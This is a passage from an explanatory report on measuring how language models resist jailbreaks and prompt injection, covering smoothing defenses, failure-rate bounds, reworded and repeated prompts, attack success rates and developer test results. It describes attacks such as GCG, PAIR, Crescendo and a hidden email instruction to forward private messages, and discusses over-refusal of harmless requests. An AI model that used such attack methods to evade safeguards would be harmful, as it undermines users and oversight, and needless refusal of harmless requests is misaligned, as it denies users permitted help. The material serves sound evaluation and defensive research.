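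To choose k, a tester finds where the fitted curve falls to the acceptable ε. For ε = 5%, the curve for scattered changes gives k = 6. The curve for consecutive changes gives k = 28, which is more than the 24 changes in the example.

The revised certificate still has a weakness, because its assumption is about a single attack string, while the fitted curves average over many. Suppose 80% of attack strings always fail once altered and 20% never do. The average α is 0.8, but the vote stops only 80% of attacks instead of the 99.4% the formula gives, because all ten altered copies succeed when the string is one of the 20%. The formula requires α for the specific string the attacker uses, which the defender doesn't know in advance.

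Both versions also assume that the attacker does not adapt the string to the random changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that adaptive attacks are possible in theory, and that persuasive requests in ordinary language survive more changes than random-looking strings do. If the assumptions hold, the certificate bounds the chance that the whole system of model, copies and vote resists one given attack string, but it does not rule out failures in a neighborhood of prompts.

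### Two smoothing defenses from 2026

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that attack strings are fragile. Its system hides all but a random selection of the tokens in the user's prompt and records whether the model would refuse or comply. It repeats this with many selections and follows the majority. The researchers also train the model on prompts with hidden tokens so that it can still recognize the request.

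Suppose a prompt has N tokens, each copy shows k of them, and an attacker replaces r. The probability that a copy hides all the replaced tokens is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

These copies are the same as before the attack. In the worst case, the remaining copies, a share of 1 − ρ, all switch from refusing to complying. Refusal loses 1 − ρ and compliance gains as much, so refusal keeps its majority if its original lead was more than 2(1 − ρ). The researchers derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem and algorithm use a threshold of 1 − 2ρ, which is lower by 1 and which the proof does not support.

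The error is serious because the proof certifies nothing when each copy shows half or more of the tokens, as in the researchers' preferred setting of 70%. A single replaced token then appears in at least half of the copies and could decide the vote. The table compares the median radius the researchers report, in replaced tokens, with the largest radius the correct condition allows for long prompts, even if the vote is nearly unanimous. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%.

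| Tokens shown | Reported radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

The system has to hide more than half of the prompt to get a valid certificate for even one replaced token. With 30% of tokens visible, it scores about 12 points lower on MMLU than with 70% visible. A valid certificate would cover the refusal decision of the retrained model with its voting procedure, at the 99.9% confidence the researchers chose. It would apply only to replaced tokens in a prompt of unchanged length, so it would not cover a string that an attacker adds.

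The measured attack results do not depend on the proof. Attacks found by GCG, an automated search for attack strings, succeeded 1.2% of the time with 70% of the tokens shown, compared with 84.2% against the undefended model.

In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) try to make smoothing less harmful to ordinary use. Like SmoothLLM, their system randomly alters characters or words in copies of the prompt, but it then restores each copy to normal text through steps such as spelling correction and paraphrasing. The model answers all the restored copies, and if most of the answers comply, the system answers the original prompt.

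Their theorem guarantees that the defense succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) )

where α is again the chance that a single copy leads to a refusal. With ten copies, a 95% guarantee requires α to be at least 0.89. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the binomial formula already gives 95% at α = 0.7. With two copies, a faster setting that the researchers also tested, the theorem can't guarantee more than 63% even if every copy leads to a refusal.

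The theorem takes α as given, and the researchers do not prove a lower bound on it for any set of attacks. The guarantee therefore covers the wrapped system only on prompts that it already refuses most of the time after altering and repairing them. The researchers' tests show how many attacks fall outside the guarantee. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, the table gives the share of attacked requests that succeeded and the accuracy on a test of following harmless instructions. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo use language models to write attacks in ordinary language.

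| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | 61.6% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 31.3% |
| Disrupt and rectify | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 58.0% |

SmoothLLM halves the model's accuracy on harmless instructions and stops few of the attacks written in ordinary language. The repair step recovers most of the lost accuracy, but AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeds on 38% of requests. When PAIR attacked the defended system directly, its success rate rose from 10% to 12%. The defense is also slow, taking 7.7 seconds to answer with ten copies, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single query.

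### Bounding how often a model fails

Testers can bound how often a model fails, which is weaker than proving that it never fails but doesn't require wrapping the model in a voting system.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds s(x), the elicitation probability from earlier sections, for a single fixed prompt. A Clopper-Pearson interval from sampled answers is often of little use here, because if harmful answers are very rare, the sample may contain none, and the lower bound is then zero.

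Their alternative uses the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so if a search finds several different harmful answers, s(x) is at least the sum of their probabilities. For example, two harmful answers with probabilities of 0.02% and 0.01% would prove that s(x) is at least 0.03%. The researchers steer the search toward harmful text to find answers that random sampling would almost never produce. The bound needs no confidence level if the grader is right about each answer. Because it is a lower bound on failure, it can prove that a model is unsafe on a prompt but not that it is safe.

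In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) bound the failure rate over a large set of conversations. They argue that any model will fail in some conversation if the set is large enough, so the existence of a failure can't separate good models from bad ones. They therefore define a probability distribution over conversations and estimate how often a randomly drawn one contains a catastrophic answer.

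The researchers started from 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote less harmful questions on related subjects, and the researchers kept 100 of them and linked those with similar meanings to form a network. They then sampled conversations from this network using several rules. Under one rule, the questions are random and some have a jailbreak text in front. Under an adaptive rule, the next question tends to move closer to the harmful goal if the model answered the last one, and further away if it refused. The researchers sampled 50 conversations for each goal and rule, used GPT-4o as the grader and computed 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals. The table gives the median lower and upper bounds on the failure rate for the 40 cybercrime goals.

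| Model | Random questions, some with a jailbreak | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b did much worse under the adaptive rule, while DeepSeek-R1 did worse under the random one. A bound therefore applies only to the distribution it came from. It also applies to the product as tested, which for Nova Premier includes built-in filters that block unsafe content and largely account for its low rates.

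If none of 50 conversations fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 7.1%. To get the upper bound below 0.1% with the same method, a tester would need about 3,700 conversations without a failure. Each interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so as many as two of the 40 intervals behind each median could be expected to miss it.

Wang and colleagues compared their results with fixed tests built from the same questions. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certified lower bound was more than five percentage points above the failure rate on single questions in 157 of the 160 combinations of goal and rule. Much of this gap arises because a conversation gives the model several chances to fail. Compared with fixed conversations of five questions each, the lower bound was more than five points higher in only 22 combinations.

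The method can also be used with other rules. *Lumos* (2025) provides a programming language for specifying such certificates. Its examples include three-question conversations in which the next question depends on whether the model complied.

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, give a worst-case bound for conversations. At each turn, an attacker who has seen the conversation so far picks the most damaging message from a small neighborhood. If the model stays safe with probability at least p at every turn, whatever the attacker picks, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. With p = 0.95, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is about 60% over 10 turns and 36% over 20.

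The researchers try to improve on this with a quantity β, the probability that a turn stays safe and also preserves most of the conversation's distance from unsafe territory. They prove a bound of βᵏ, but by their definitions β can't be larger than p, because a turn that meets both conditions also meets the first. The new bound is therefore no better than pᵏ. Any apparent gain can come only from estimating the two numbers in different ways, and the researchers estimate β by sampling instead of proving it.

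The neighborhoods are also small. The main tests allow five character edits per message, and the proof covers only misspelled versions of the reference messages, not attacks that change their meaning. The researchers ran one such attack, modeled on Crescendo, which leads a model toward harmful answers gradually over several messages. The share of conversations that stayed safe was 19 to 30 percentage points above the computed bound, but a stronger attack of the same kind could still push it below the bound.

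## How much do safety scores change when a prompt is merely reworded?

Proofs cover few of the ways people word their requests, so most evidence on language models comes from trying variants of each prompt and counting failures. In the simplest tests, researchers choose the variants before seeing any answers, whereas an adaptive attack uses the model's earlier answers to choose the next variant. Even the simplest tests often find failures that the original prompts don't trigger. But sending the same prompt again can also turn a refusal into an unsafe answer, and most studies of rewording don't measure how often that happens.

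### A few requests account for all the failures

Heverin's study of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 began with requests for ransomware notes, keyloggers (programs that secretly record typing) and other malware. He checked by hand that the model refused each one, then made 25 variants of it. Some variants gave the model a role, such as researcher, or made the request hypothetical. Others changed the amount of detail requested, added a restriction, or asked for a more abstract description. He classified each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help, and both kinds of help count as failures in the table.

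| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused seed prompts | 65 | 66 |
| Variants tested | 1,625 | 1,649 |
| Variants with partial help | 0.98% | 1.70% |
| Variants with full help | 3.38% | 3.58% |
| Variants that failed | 4.37% | 5.28% |
| Seeds with at least one failure | 27.7% | 31.8% |
| Same, if failures were independent | 67% | 74% |

The last row applies the earlier formula for independent tries to 25 variants. The observed shares are less than half as large because the failures cluster. GPT-4o's 71 failures all came from 18 of the 65 seeds, and GPT-4.1's 87 failures came from 21. About one in six variants of those seeds failed.

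The type of request explains part of the clustering. Variants of requests for ransomware notes failed 16.0% of the time with GPT-4o and 24.0% with GPT-4.1, while requests for malware code never failed with either. The kind of rewording mattered much less. Its association with the outcome was only 0.08 and 0.09 for the two models, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

Because of the clustering, the result's precision depends mainly on the number of seeds. The 95% intervals for the share of seeds with a failure run from about 18% to 40% for GPT-4o and from 22% to 44% for GPT-4.1, so the difference between the models could easily be due to chance.

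Every seed was a prompt the model had refused, so rewording could only make the result worse, and the figures can't show how often it makes a response safer. Zhou and colleagues also included requests that the models had answered. They made 20 comparisons, each between one type of rewording and the original. Only six differences were statistically significant, and in most of these the reworded prompts got fewer unsafe answers.

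Some of Heverin's variants also ask for content that is less harmful. If the added restriction is to stay general and leave out working details, a model that gives a general description may be behaving well. Zhou and colleagues checked for this problem by having a grader judge whether each variant kept its harmful intent. By this measure, 92% to 94% of paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions kept it, but only 82% of indirect requests did. Excluding the variants that had lost their harmful intent lowered the share of requests for which Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

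The models are also old. GPT-4o scored 0.56 out of 1 on the English prompts of *AIR-BENCH Live*, compared with 0.91 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so GPT-4o's failure rates are a poor guide to newer models. Heverin also doesn't describe sampling any variant more than once, so we don't know how many of the failures would have occurred without rewording.

### Rewording harmless requests

A new wording can also lead a model to refuse something harmless. Zhou and colleagues ran 250 safe prompts through the same rewordings. Depending on the model, 6% to 18% of these prompts were answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other. Among harmful requests, 5% to 13% got a safe response in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other. The two sets of prompts cover different topics, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that rewording makes models less predictable in general,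 not just less safe.

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested whether rewording a harmless prompt changes whether a model refuses it. They built ParaGuard, a set of about 10,000 prompts, by taking 2,000 seeds from existing tests of over-refusal and generating five paraphrases of each. Automatic checks kept only paraphrases that were similar in meaning, were not near-copies, and got a middling score from classifiers that look for harmful text. They ran each model at temperature zero and used a list of refusal phrases to identify refusals.

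An ordinary refusal rate counts refusals without asking whether the model answered something very similar. ParaGuard's measures compare each refused prompt r with the five most similar prompts that the model answered. For each answered prompt a, the researchers calculate

confusion score(a, r) = 0.4 × token drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Token drift is the difference between the numbers that represent the two prompts' tokens. Probability shift is the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens, and perplexity contrast is the difference in how poorly the model predicts each prompt as a whole. The refused prompt's score is the average over its five neighbors. The researchers use these scores to calculate an overall average (the Confusion Index), the share of refusals scoring at least 0.75 (the Confusion Rate) and the standard deviation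 (the Confusion Depth). The table shows five of the nine models.

| | Prompts refused | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| o3 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 29.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.81% | 0.695 | 6.1% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refuse almost equally often, but their Confusion Rates differ by about 40 percentage points. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Mistral's refusals contradict its other answers far more often than Qwen's do. They also found that Mistral's Confusion Rate was lower when it refused risky-sounding paraphrases (28%) than when it refused close, low-risk ones (59%), but these figures come from only 18 and 32 refusals, respectively.

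All nine models have an average Confusion Index between 0.67 and 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04. This modest difference in averages becomes a huge difference in rates because the cutoff of 0.75 falls in the middle of Llama 2's scores and far above most of Qwen's. The score is also hard to interpret because all three of its parts increase as the model treats the two prompts as less alike, while one would expect the worst contradictions to involve prompts that are nearly the same.

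A simpler measure is the share of seeds for which a model refuses some wordings but not others. For harmful requests, Zhou and colleagues report a share of 15% to 18% for the two GPT models and 38.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Refusals can also cluster on particular wordings instead of particular requests. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) reports that models refused to recommend doctors 31% of the time overall and nursing homes 40% of the time, with wording accounting for nearly all of the variation. The models never refused when the prompt asked for a list, but refused 64% to 84% of the time when it was worded around advice or trust. If every seed's neighborhood includes one such wording, nearly every seed will have at least one refusal, as every seed had one failure for Model B in the earlier example.

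### Worst wordings and random typing errors

RobustAlpacaEval, Cao and colleagues' 2024 test of ordinary requests, is one precedent for reporting performance on the worst wording. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and corrected them. The score is the estimated chance that a model's answer beats one from GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 2 70B scored 32.2% on the original wordings and averaged 29.2% across wordings. Its score was 54.9% using the best-scoring wording of each request and 9.4% using the worst. Larger Llama 2 models did better on average, but their scores varied just as much from wording to wording.

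The worst wording for one model was rarely the worst for another. Two Gemma models had the same worst wording on about 13% of requests, compared with the 9% expected by chance with eleven wordings. Three Llama 2 models all had the same worst wording on 2% of requests, compared with 0.8% by chance. A tester therefore can't assume that the worst wordings for one model are also the worst for the next.

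Some of the gap between the average score and the score for the worst wording may also be due to chance, since scores can vary even across repeated tries at the same prompt.

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, tested random changes, which take no skill to make. They made 25 copies of each of 450 harmful prompts, with small random errors in each copy, and tested 17 models. At temperature zero, the share of requests that succeeded rose by up to 11 to 21 percentage points for models from the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 families. Errors scattered through the prompt raised this share more than a block of random characters inserted in one place. Because a grader that reads 25 answers will sometimes be wrong, they counted a request as successful only if a minimum share of the verdicts were unsafe. They set that minimum with the help of human judgments on 1,220 examples.

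They also repeated the test at higher temperatures, where a model can give 25 different answers to an unaltered prompt. In this comparison, adding random errors mostly lowered the success rate, though deleting characters still raised it for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3. For the other models, an attacker would have done at least as well by sending the same prompt 25 times.

### Asking the same question again

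Larsen measured this chance variation with a Safety Stability Index, the share of a prompt's 20 answers that received the most common verdict. If the grader finds 14 refusals, four cases of partial help and two of full compliance, the index is 14/20, or 0.7. An index of 1 means all 20 answers received the same verdict. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one change of verdict among five answers at the same temperature.

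| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Over all 20 answers, the verdict changed on an average of 24.9% of prompts. If partial help counts as unsafe, as in the failure rates for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 above, the figure is 17.8%. The comparison with Heverin's 27.7% is loose because these models are much smaller than GPT-4o and the changes include prompts that the model usually answered. Still, repetition alone can produce effects about as large as those reported for rewording.

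Instability was also concentrated in a minority of prompts. Most prompts had an index of 1, and the least stable were mainly requests for copyrighted text, where it is less clear what counts as harm.

Some of the changes in verdict came from the grader. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 gave identical text all five times for 643 prompts, and the grader's verdicts differed on one of them. Qwen 2.5 gave identical text all five times for only 154 prompts, and the verdicts differed on nine. At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes of verdict at that temperature were therefore grading errors.

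For Llama 3.1, Larsen also calculated how often the verdict on a single answer matched the majority verdict on five. They matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Using three answers instead of one raised the match rate at temperature 1.0 to 94.8%. However, a majority verdict is a poor guide to worst-case safety, because a prompt with two unsafe answers out of five still counts as safe.

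*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) collected up to 100 answers to each of 90 prompts. With three answers per prompt at temperature zero, the open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B scored nearly the same on safety, at 0.989 and 0.978. With 100 answers per prompt, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%. Broadwater concludes that testing with only a few answers per prompt hides large differences between models.

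Taking more samples makes an average more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. Under the point system used for the three-answer scores, the 100-answer results are about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma, compared with 0.989 and 0.978 from three answers. Chance is very unlikely to explain these differences, so the two tests probably differed in something besides the number of samples, such as how the answers were graded. More samples do reveal more prompts with at least one failure, as happened for all four models in the study.

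The comparison also depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

| Counted as failure | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Also answers without a clear refusal | 1.7% | 19.5% |
| Also gibberish | 7.8% | 19.5% |

Gemma fails about 4, 11 or 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS, depending on the definition of failure. The middle row includes answers that steer the user toward something safer without explicitly refusing, which many testers would consider safe.

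### Separating wording from chance

To tell the two effects apart, a tester needs several answers to each variant. Let s be the probability that one answer to a given wording is unsafe, and let s̄ be its average over all the wordings of a seed. The variance of the outcome then splits into two parts:

s̄(1 − s̄) = [mean of s(1 − s)] + [variance of s across wordings]

The mean of s(1 − s) measures how much answers vary when the same wording is sent repeatedly, and the variance of s measures the variation due to wording. One answer per wording is enough to estimate the sum of these two quantities, but not to estimate each one separately.

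Suppose a seed has 25 wordings and an average failure rate of 4%. Every wording could fail 4% of the time, or one wording could always fail while the other 24 never do. The total variance is 0.0384 either way, and a single answer per wording might well produce one failure in both cases. With ten answers per wording, a tester can expect about ten failures, which will be spread over about eight wordings if every wording has the same risk, but will all come from the same wording if only one is bad.

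Even with ten answers per wording, the highest observed failure rate is a misleading estimate of the worst case. If every wording fails 4% of the time, there is a 78% chance that at least one of the 25 will fail two or more times in ten, an observed failure rate of at least 20%. The tester can correct for this by re-estimating the worst-scoring wording's failure rate from a fresh set of answers.

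A simpler check is to send the original prompt as many times as there are variants and compare how many prompts fail each way. Zhou and colleagues did this for two of their five models, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, sending each of the 370 original requests five times at temperature zero. The text of DeepSeek-V3's answers changed in 98% of repeats, but no request went from safe to unsafe with either model. With 370 requests, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The other four wordings exposed new failures on 9.2% of requests with GPT-4o mini and 6.2% with DeepSeek-V3, so rewording caused nearly all of the additional failures for these models at temperature zero.

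The result doesn't hold in every setup. Larsen found that verdicts changed at temperature zero on all four of his models. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed between runs at temperature zero. These changes nearly canceled out, so the average scores hardly moved. They don't cancel out in a worst-case score, because one unsafe answer is enough to fail a seed.

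Choosing seeds because the model refused them also introduces regression to the mean. A prompt with a 20% failure rate gets a refusal four times out of five, so it can easily enter the test as a "refused" seed and then fail later with no change in wording.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how to account for chance variation between answers, in this case for prompts that a model refuses too often. The researchers rewrote 265 requests to ask for less dangerous material on the same topic and collected four new answers to each. They then calculated how many rewritten requests would get four answers without a refusal if rewriting had no effect. For example, a prompt refused in two of four earlier tries would have about a 12% chance of getting four such answers, after allowing for uncertainty about its true refusal rate. Over all 265 requests,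 they expected about 29 such cases and observed 263.

That difference is too large to be due to chance. But the rewritten prompts asked for something less harmful, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of wording alone. It shows instead how much a model's behavior can change when a variant softens the request, as some variants for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did.

### Newer models

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 115 dual-use requests, each worded five ways. Dual-use requests could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. On average, a model answered all five wordings safely for 53% of requests and all five unsafely for 21%. For 25%, only some of the answers were safe.

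The average worst-case score on these requests is therefore 53%. The neighborhood average must be between about 58% and 74%, depending on how many of the five answers were unsafe for requests that received both safe and unsafe answers. GPT-5.4's helpfulness score, which drops to zero if an answer is unsafe, varied by 0.27 on average across the five wordings, but by only 0.08 among its safe answers, so most of the variation came from answers switching between safe and unsafe.

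Uppaal and colleagues ran the commercial models at their default temperatures and don't report testing any wording more than once. If every wording of a request had the same 20% chance of an unsafe answer, five answers would include both safe and unsafe ones 67% of the time. The mixed results in 25% of cases could therefore reflect wording, chance or both.

There appear to be no published tests of the leading models of late 2026 that reword each request without changing its meaning and sample every wording several times. Filters would complicate such a test. On *AIR-BENCH Live*, filters blocked every prompt to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 before it reached the model. In such cases, rewording tests the filter first, and the model's own failures show up only on wordings that the filter lets through.

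## How is the worst case measured against an attacker?

Unlike most rewording tests, a jailbreak test lets an attacker search for failures, so the score depends on both the model and how the tester sets up the search.

### From a search to a score

A tester has to fix five things:

- the harmful requests, which serve as the seed prompts
- the attacker, which may be a stored list of attack prompts, a program, another language model or a person
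- the attacker budget, meaning the number of attempts or the computing effort allowed per request
- the grader
- the rule for counting a success

The neighborhood of a request is then every prompt the attacker could send within the budget. An attacker that reacts to answers will send different prompts to different models, so the tester can keep the attacker and the budget constant but not the prompts.

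At first, most research teams made all these choices for themselves, so their success rates couldn't be compared. Mazeika and colleagues tried to fix this in 2024 with HarmBench, a set of 510 harmful requests with a common grader. They ran 18 kinds of attack against 33 models and defenses. JailbreakBench, the benchmark in Robey's dissertation, followed the same year. It has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and its team published the attack prompts so that others could rerun them.

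MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, compares a model's ordinary safety score with its score under attack. In the first version of its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark, from October 2025, text models scored about 20 percentage points lower on average under attack. The gap can be far larger for a single model. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested a leading Chinese model with requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It complied with 0.3% of the direct requests and up to 99.4% under an attack that reused one short text for every request.

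Some newer scores combine ordinary results with results under attack. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public safety tests with the company's own test of common attack techniques, and also rewards models for answering harmless requests. A single index number can't show the gap between ordinary results and results under attack, because strong results elsewhere can offset weak results under attack.

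What counts as a success can matter as much as the attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the report on testing published with the model, describes a test in which the company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. The testers reported 11 possible breaks. By Anthropic's account, all 11 consisted of requests that its policy permits, such as fixing a flaw or explaining a type of flaw. In four of them, the testers still got a working attack with the help of a second, weaker model. The number of successes is therefore 0, 4 or 11, depending on whether a success means a policy violation, a working attack or a possible break reported by the testers.

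### Counting attempts and counting requests

Suppose an attacker makes n attempts on each of m requests, and let yᵢⱼ be 1 if attempt j on request i succeeds and 0 if it fails. There are two common attack success rates:

- Per attempt: (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ yᵢⱼ
- Per request: (1/m) Σᵢ [maximum of yᵢⱼ over all n attempts]

The per-attempt rate, the share of all attempts that succeed, is an average, like the neighborhood average. The per-request rate is the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds, and subtracting it from 1 gives a worst-case score for a given attacker and attempt budget. With n attempts per request, the per-request rate is at least as high as the per-attempt rate and at most n times as high. For example, with 200 attempts per request and a per-attempt rate of 0.5%, the per-request rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 100%.

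Most published results that include both rates concern prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that a model reads while doing a task. For example, if a model is summarizing a user's inbox, an attacker could send an email containing a hidden instruction to forward private messages. The attacker is a third party rather than the user, and testers use scenarios instead of harmful requests. Grading is often easier than for chat because a program can check whether the model forwarded the messages.

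In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports ten attempts in each of 389 web-browsing scenarios, without additional safeguards. The table shows the results with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before it answers. The last column applies the formula for independent tries and is a rough guide, since the models may not have encountered every attack.

| | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Same, if attempts were independent |
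|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.29% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.40% | 18.8% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.45% | 54.2% | 90% |

For the two older models, failures cluster in particular scenarios, as they clustered on particular requests in the rewording tests. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in only eight scenarios, which is too few to tell whether its failures cluster too.

A safeguard can greatly reduce the share of attempts that succeed without reducing the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In September 2026, Anthropic reported tests in 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts in each. The stronger of two attackers succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on Claude Opus 5. Adding probes, which inspect incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it, reduced this to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.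 The probes therefore help a user who runs into a single attack by chance, but they don't stop an attacker who can try 200 times.

The two rates can also rank models differently. In 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, two of 2,800 attack attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, each in a different scenario. Five attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore did better per attempt but worse per scenario, although Anthropic points out that the per-attempt difference could be noise.

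### What the developers report

OpenAI has reported a worst-case measure for jailbreaks, called the worst-case defender success rate, since at least July 2026. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), attackers held conversations with the model in which they could probe, adapt and escalate. The later card for GPT-6 Astra explains that, with a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. The rate therefore cannot rise as n grows, and OpenAI plots it as a curve.

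GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI called the results "directional rather than definitive", partly because a single grading mistake can turn a success into a failure at a high budget. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those used in its training. Both tests ran the model without the filters that screen conversations in the finished product.

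The Astra card also includes averages, such as the share of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that the model refused. Another average, the share of hidden-instruction attacks that the model resisted, rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. These attacks came from GPT-Red, an OpenAI model trained to attack other models.

OpenAI also had Astra tested by Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. Gray Swan collects attacks that worked on several models and replays them against new models. It then estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within 1, 10 or 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios. For Astra, the estimated chance within 15 attempts was 8.5%.

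That is far from 99.79% resistance, and the number of attempts explains only part of the difference. If 0.21% of attempts succeed on average and repeated attempts in a scenario are independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 is 3.1% when every scenario is equally risky, and lower when some are riskier than others. The rest must come from differences in the attacks or the test conditions.

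Anthropic used Gray Swan's test on Claude Opus 5 in July. The attacker's chance of success was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. By September, Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks. The next table shows results from this larger version. The OpenAI models' figures come from the Astra card, and the others come from Anthropic.

| | Chance of success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
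| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

This is about the closest to a like-for-like comparison in the developers' own cards. The two companies used nearly the same number of attacks (1,810 and 1,804), and Gray Swan ran both sets of tests, but the safeguards differed. OpenAI submitted a version of Astra with safeguards on. Anthropic's models had general filters but not their probes for hidden instructions. Gemini 3.7 Flash ran as Google offers it to customers, with whatever safeguards that includes.

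Fable 5.1's score also depends on only five successful attacks in 7,124 test runs, so the true rate per run could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.16%.

Each scenario has about 49 stored attacks on average, so an attacker with 15 attempts can miss the most effective one. If exactly one of the 49 always worked, an attacker who picked 15 of them at random would include it only 31% of the time.

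Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares 54 models, including newer Google models, on the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past their safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, this chance was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. With only one attempt per request, the success rate is the same whether we count attempts or requests, and the figures can't show how quickly the risk grows for someone who keeps trying.

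### Why fixed sets of attacks go stale

Developers can train new models to resist attacks that are already known, so a fixed set of attacks soon becomes too easy. OpenAI's scores on two older prompt-injection tests show how fast this can happen:

| | Attacks through connected services | Attacks through search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
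| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

OpenAI dropped both tests from the Astra card because recent models had nearly reached the maximum score. GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score on the first test in July, but Gray Swan found that an attacker had a 20.0% chance of success against it within 15 attempts, according to results Anthropic published that month.

Anthropic has retired a test for the same reason. Its system card for Opus 4.6 still included Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, on which an attacker had a 21.7% chance of success within 100 attempts when the model used extended thinking. A few models later, Anthropic stopped using the benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

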